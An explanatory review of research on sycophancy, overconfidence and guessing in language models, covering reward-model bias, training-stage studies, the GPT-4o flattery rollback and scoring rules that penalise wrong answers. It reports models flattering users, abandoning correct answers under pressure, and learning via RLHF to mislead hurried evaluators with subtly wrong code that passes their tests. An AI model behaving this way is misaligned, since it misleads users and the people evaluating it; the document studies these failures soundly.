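Sycophancy is a model's tendency to go along with users' beliefs at the expense of accuracy. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, found it in all five AI assistants they tested, across four kinds of writing task. In existing records of people's choices, they found that people were more likely to prefer an answer that matched the user's views. Both people and reward models sometimes ranked a convincingly written sycophantic answer above a correct one.

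Shapira and colleagues measured how often reward models favour answers that agree with a user's mistake. They took factual questions and added a mistaken belief from the user, such as "I think the answer is X but I'm really not sure". For each question, they had a model write 64 answers that agreed with the mistake and 64 that corrected it, and scored them with publicly available reward models. On roughly 30% to 40% of the questions, the answers that agreed scored higher on average.

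They then had a model write several answers to each question and kept the one with the highest score. Choosing from more answers made the result more sycophantic on questions where the reward model favoured agreement, and less sycophantic on the others. This supports their explanation and also shows that the same reward model can add errors on some questions and remove them on others.

Preference feedback can also reward answers whose faults are hard to see. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024) compared people's judgements of a model's answers with the correct results, before and after training on such feedback. The model did not get better at the tasks, but people accepted its wrong answers more often, by about 24 percentage points on questions about a long text and 18 points on programming tasks. The trained model wrote partly wrong programs that passed all the evaluators'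 own tests. Its programs were also harder to read and contained fewer of the common errors that people look for.

Nobody trained that model to deceive. The evaluators had only a few minutes for each answer, and the model was not penalized for anything they missed. The result therefore applies more to hurried raters than to experts with time to check, but developers who need many thousands of ratings cannot review every answer thoroughly.

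A similar problem affected a widely used product in April 2025, when OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o because it had made the model too flattering. According to OpenAI, the update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which, together with other changes, weakened the main reward signal that had been keeping sycophancy in check. Because OpenAI changed several things at once, it is unclear from this episode how much of the flattery came from the ratings.

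Developers can cause similar errors without using ratings. Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2025) trained five models on examples of warm, empathetic answers. The warm versions had error rates 10 to 30 percentage points higher than the original models on tasks such as answering medical questions and resisting conspiracy theories. They were also more likely to endorse a user's false belief, especially when the user sounded sad. Their scores on standard tests of ability hardly changed, so a developer who relied on those tests would have missed the problem.

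### Is preference feedback the main cause?

Tests at each stage of training complicate the view, held by many researchers, that sycophancy comes mainly from preference feedback. In *Don't Blame The Preferences*, Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026) studied three small models, SmolLM3, OLMo 3 and Tülu 3, whose developers had released copies from every stage. The developers trained each base model first on worked examples of questions and answers, then on preferences between answers.

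In one test, the researchers measured clear errors by asking the model mathematical and medical questions, disputing its answers with increasingly forceful objections, and recording how often it abandoned a correct answer for a wrong one.

| Model | Base model | After worked examples | After preference feedback | Final version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmolLM3 | 66% | 53% | 48% | 43% |
| OLMo 3 | 78% | 61% | 64% | 68% |
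| Tülu 3 | 59% | 51% | 45% | 46% |

Preference feedback made two of the three models less likely to give in. Two other tests measured agreement with users' opinions and flattering responses to their personal problems. Across the nine combinations of model and test, preference feedback raised sycophancy in four, by an average of 4.2 percentage points, lowered it in four and left one unchanged. The average change over all nine was about 0.3 points.

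Human preferences may still have had an indirect influence. Yang and colleagues point out that other companies' models, which had already gone through preference training, wrote many of the worked examples. A new model could therefore learn a tendency to agree from these examples before its own developers collected any ratings. In all three families, the preferred answers in the preference data showed stronger internal signs of sycophancy than the rejected ones.

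Training that does not use human preferences can also make a model agree more with users' opinions. OLMo 3's agreement rose most, by 11.7 points, in the last stage of training, when developers rewarded answers that a program could verify. Replacing human raters with automatic scoring is therefore not a sure way to prevent sycophancy.

Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026) argue in *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* that the word "sycophancy" covers two behaviours with different origins. They gave multiple-choice questions to 13 versions of models from five families. When the prompt included a claim such as "I think the answer is B", even base models moved towards B. The base models also gave more weight to a claim from a professor than to one from a stranger who was usually wrong. Human ratings cannot have caused this, because base models have not yet been trained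 on them.

The other behaviour appeared only after post-training. When the user replied to a correct answer with "Are you sure? I don't think that's right", the base models mostly kept their answer. The released models changed more than half of the correct answers they held least firmly, and between 6% and 52% of those they held most firmly. The objection contained no evidence, so it was no reason to change a correct answer.

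Yang and colleagues' base models abandoned their answers far more often than Yao and colleagues' did, but they also faced stronger objections. Yang and colleagues began with simple disagreement and moved on to false reasons and citations, while Yao and colleagues' objection gave no reason. Both studies found that preference feedback has no uniform effect. In Yao and colleagues' test, it made Tülu 3 less likely to abandon an answer and OLMo-2 more likely.

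These results are compatible with Shapira and colleagues' mathematics. If reward models score agreement above correction on 30% to 40% of questions and below it on the rest, preference feedback could leave the average almost unchanged while increasing errors on particular questions. The stage-by-stage studies mostly used models with 3 to 8 billion parameters, which are small by current standards, so they don't show how much preference feedback contributes to sycophancy in the largest assistants.

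### Confidence after post-training

An answer changes only if the user's influence outweighs the model's original confidence in it. Yao and colleagues measured this confidence as the lead of the model's preferred option over the next one. Post-training made this lead two to twenty times as large. Some released models therefore changed their answers less often than their base models when a claim appeared in the prompt, even though the claim influenced them just as much. Their greater confidence also made them harder to correct when they were wrong.

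Post-training made the models more confident, but it changed accuracy by only a few points on three of the four sets of questions. The released models typically gave their preferred answer a probability of 89% or more, well above their accuracy. Yao and colleagues stress that they measured firmness and not calibration, but a gap this large is a sign of overconfidence.

The pattern resembles what OpenAI reported for GPT-4 in 2023. On a set of multiple-choice questions, the probability the base model gave an answer differed from how often that answer was right by an average of 0.7 percentage points. After post-training, the average gap was 7.4 points. The later results suggest that the problem persisted in small open models, but they do not show how well calibrated the leading models of 2026 are.

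One likely reason is that training for the best score rewards a model for always giving its most probable answer. Suppose a calibrated model gives one answer a 70% chance of being right and another 30%. If it gives the two answers in those proportions, it will be right 58% of the time (0.7² + 0.3²). If it always gives the first answer, it will be right 70% of the time. Training therefore pushes the probability of the first answer towards 100%, although the evidence for it is no stronger.

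In this example, the loss of calibration reduces errors. It causes harm later, when a user or program relies on the model's probabilities to decide which answers to check. A model can still report its confidence in words or by abstaining, but only if developers reward it for doing so.

### Why guessing pays

Most tests give developers an incentive to build models that guess when unsure. Kalai and colleagues compare language models to students taking an exam that awards one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or a blank. A student who is only 10% sure should still guess, because a guess earns 0.1 points on average and a blank earns none. They examined ten popular tests for language models and found that nine graded answers only as right or wrong, with no credit for "I don't know". The tenth, WildBench, may give it partial credit, but could still score it below a fairly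 good answer that contains false statements.

Suppose two models each know the answers to 60 out of 100 questions and have a 25% chance of guessing each of the others correctly. The cautious model answers only the 60 it knows and makes no errors. The other also guesses on the remaining 40, and gets 70 right and 30 wrong in total. An ordinary test counts only correct answers, so the guesser wins 70 to 60. A developer who picks the version with the higher score will pick the guesser.

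Kalai and colleagues propose deducting points for wrong answers and stating the rule in the question. The model should answer only if it is more than t confident, where t is a chosen threshold. A right answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer costs t/(1 − t) points. If the model has probability p of being right, its average score for answering is

p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t)

This is above zero exactly when p is greater than t. At t = 0.75, the penalty is 0.75/0.25, or 3 points. (The paper gives 2, which doesn't match its own formula.) An answer with an 80% chance of being right then earns 0.2 points on average, and one with a 70% chance loses 0.2. In the example with two models, the cautious one still scores 60, while the guesser's score falls to 70 − 90 = −20.

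Some human exams have used milder versions of this rule. The American SAT once deducted a quarter of a point for a wrong answer to a question with five options. This corresponds to a threshold of 20%, the chance that a random guess is right. The deduction removed the advantage of guessing at random, but students who could rule out one option still gained on average by guessing.

Stating the threshold matters because the right amount of caution depends on the use. Someone brainstorming shop names may welcome guesses that would be dangerous in a prescription. If the penalty is hidden, developers have to choose one level of caution for every user, whereas a stated threshold lets the same model answer freely at 50% and mostly abstain at 90%. Kalai and colleagues want the main tests to adopt such thresholds, because a separate test for hallucinations has little effect if all the others reward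 guessing.

Putting the scoring rule in the prompt does not make a model follow it well. Without a consistency check, all four models in the SimpleQA experiment scored worse under such a rule than if they had always abstained. The models tested on the halting problem rarely answered "unknown" despite a heavy penalty for false claims. A penalty can reveal overconfidence in a test, but a model that misjudges its chance of being right cannot respond to the penalty correctly.

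Using such a penalty during training may work better. In *Beyond Binary Rewards*, Damani and colleagues (2025) trained models to state their confidence along with each answer. A right answer earned one point, and every answer, right or wrong, lost the square of the difference between the stated confidence and the result (1 if right, 0 if wrong). Under this rule, a model that is right 60% of the time and says so earns 0.36 points on average, while one that is equally accurate but claims to be certain earns only 0.2. *Beyond Binary Rewards* reports much better calibration and no loss of accuracy. This rule differs from Kalai and colleagues' penalty, but the findings support their view that changing the rewards can change how a model handles uncertainty.

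A scoring rule can penalise a wrong answer only if the grader recognises that it is wrong. A human rater who can't tell a guess from a known fact, and who prefers a specific date to "sometime in autumn", will reward the model for inventing a date, whatever the official scoring rule.

### When the best answer is not allowed

Developers also restrict what a model may output, for example by training it to refuse dangerous requests or to avoid firm medical advice. *On the Limits of Prompt-Conditioned Language Models as General-Purpose Solvers* (Mguni, Ma and Wang, 2026) proves that such restrictions can by themselves create a minimum level of error that more data or a larger model does not reduce. If the output the user wants is not permitted, even a model that understands the request perfectly can only give the nearest permitted substitute.

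Their example is a system that estimates the chance that a patient needs urgent care. A cautious policy stops it from stating a probability above some maximum, q. If the true probability p is higher than q, the best it can do is state q. They measure the gap that remains by

gap = p × ln(p/q) + (1 − p) × ln((1 − p)/(1 − q))

The gap is zero when the two probabilities are equal and grows as they move apart. If the true chance is 90% and the policy allows no more than 60%, the gap is about 0.23. If this happens in a tenth of all cases, the average gap is at least 0.023, however good the model is.

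The proof is short because it follows almost directly from the definition of a restriction. The result's practical importance depends on how often a policy excludes the best answer, which the paper does not measure. The gap is also not an error rate, since a doctor who acts on any probability above 50% would make the same decision whether the system put the probability that urgent care is needed at 60% or at the true 90%.

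The theorem compares a restricted model with a perfect one, but real models are imperfect, and a restriction can bring them closer to the truth. If an overconfident model assigns a 99% chance to an outcome whose true chance is 80%, the gap is about 0.43. A policy that limits the model to 90% would reduce the gap to 0.04. The same limit would make the model less accurate when the true chance is 99%, so whether it helps depends on how overconfident the model is.

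Mguni and colleagues measure the gap against what the user wants, which is only one possible standard. If a model refuses to give the maximum safe dose of a common painkiller, it has failed the user, but it has said nothing false and may have worked as its developer intended. If a model refuses to explain how to poison a neighbour, most people would call the refusal correct, even though the user would not.

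A refusal is therefore best counted as an abstention, separately from right and wrong answers. Whether the system should have abstained depends on harm and usefulness, which a measure of truth doesn't capture. The emergency example is different because the restricted system states a probability instead of abstaining. It could have determined that this probability was too low, so stating it is an error by the standard of truth as well as by the user's. A policy that let the system say "I can't give a reliable figure, so please see a doctor now" would avoid the false number.

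### Errors that human feedback removes

Preference feedback became popular partly because it made models more truthful. In 2022, OpenAI used it to turn GPT-3 into InstructGPT. On tasks such as summarising, where the answer should use only information in the prompt, GPT-3 made up information 41% of the time and InstructGPT 21% of the time. Kalai and colleagues, who criticise the way developers score models, note that RLHF and related methods have reduced hallucinations, including common misconceptions and conspiracy theories.

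The formula that shows how a slight preference for agreement becomes a habit also explains these gains. Suppose a base model repeats a popular myth half the time because the myth is common in its training text, and raters who know better choose the true answer 90% of the time. Training at β = 1 cuts the myth to 10% of answers, and at β = 2 to about 1%. A 90% preference for the truth has a much faster effect than a 55% preference for flattery. Human feedback is therefore most useful where most raters can recognise the error, and most likely to do harm where a wrong answer looks as good as a right one or is more pleasant to read.

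Santosh Vempala, one of Kalai's co-authors, goes further in a talk about their paper, arguing that post-training could in principle eliminate hallucinations. The base-model bound does not rule this out. In his view, the obstacle is that tests penalize "I don't know" as harshly as a false answer.

People also notice errors that nobody thought to test for. Before OpenAI released the flattering version of GPT-4o, the model had done well in automatic tests and a trial with users, but OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy. Some expert testers said that the model felt slightly wrong, but OpenAI released it anyway, and users recognised the problem within days. Users as a group had also given the thumbs-up ratings that rewarded flattery in individual answers, but they objected to it once they saw the overall pattern.

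Shapira and colleagues propose a correction that keeps most of the benefit of ratings. Developers would subtract a fixed amount from the score of any answer that agrees with a user's false belief, just enough to stop training from making such answers more common. In the example where raters prefer agreement 55% of the time, that amount is 0.2 points. This requires a program that reliably detects agreement with a false belief, and a model might learn to agree in ways the program misses.

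They also suggest having someone other than the prompt's writer rate the answers. The writer may hold a mistaken belief expressed in the prompt, and will then prefer the answer that confirms it. Someone else is less likely to share that belief. They conjecture that using independent raters would therefore produce less sycophantic models, but have not tested this. Independent raters would not remove the bias completely, since a rater who knows the user is wrong may still choose the answer that seems kinder.
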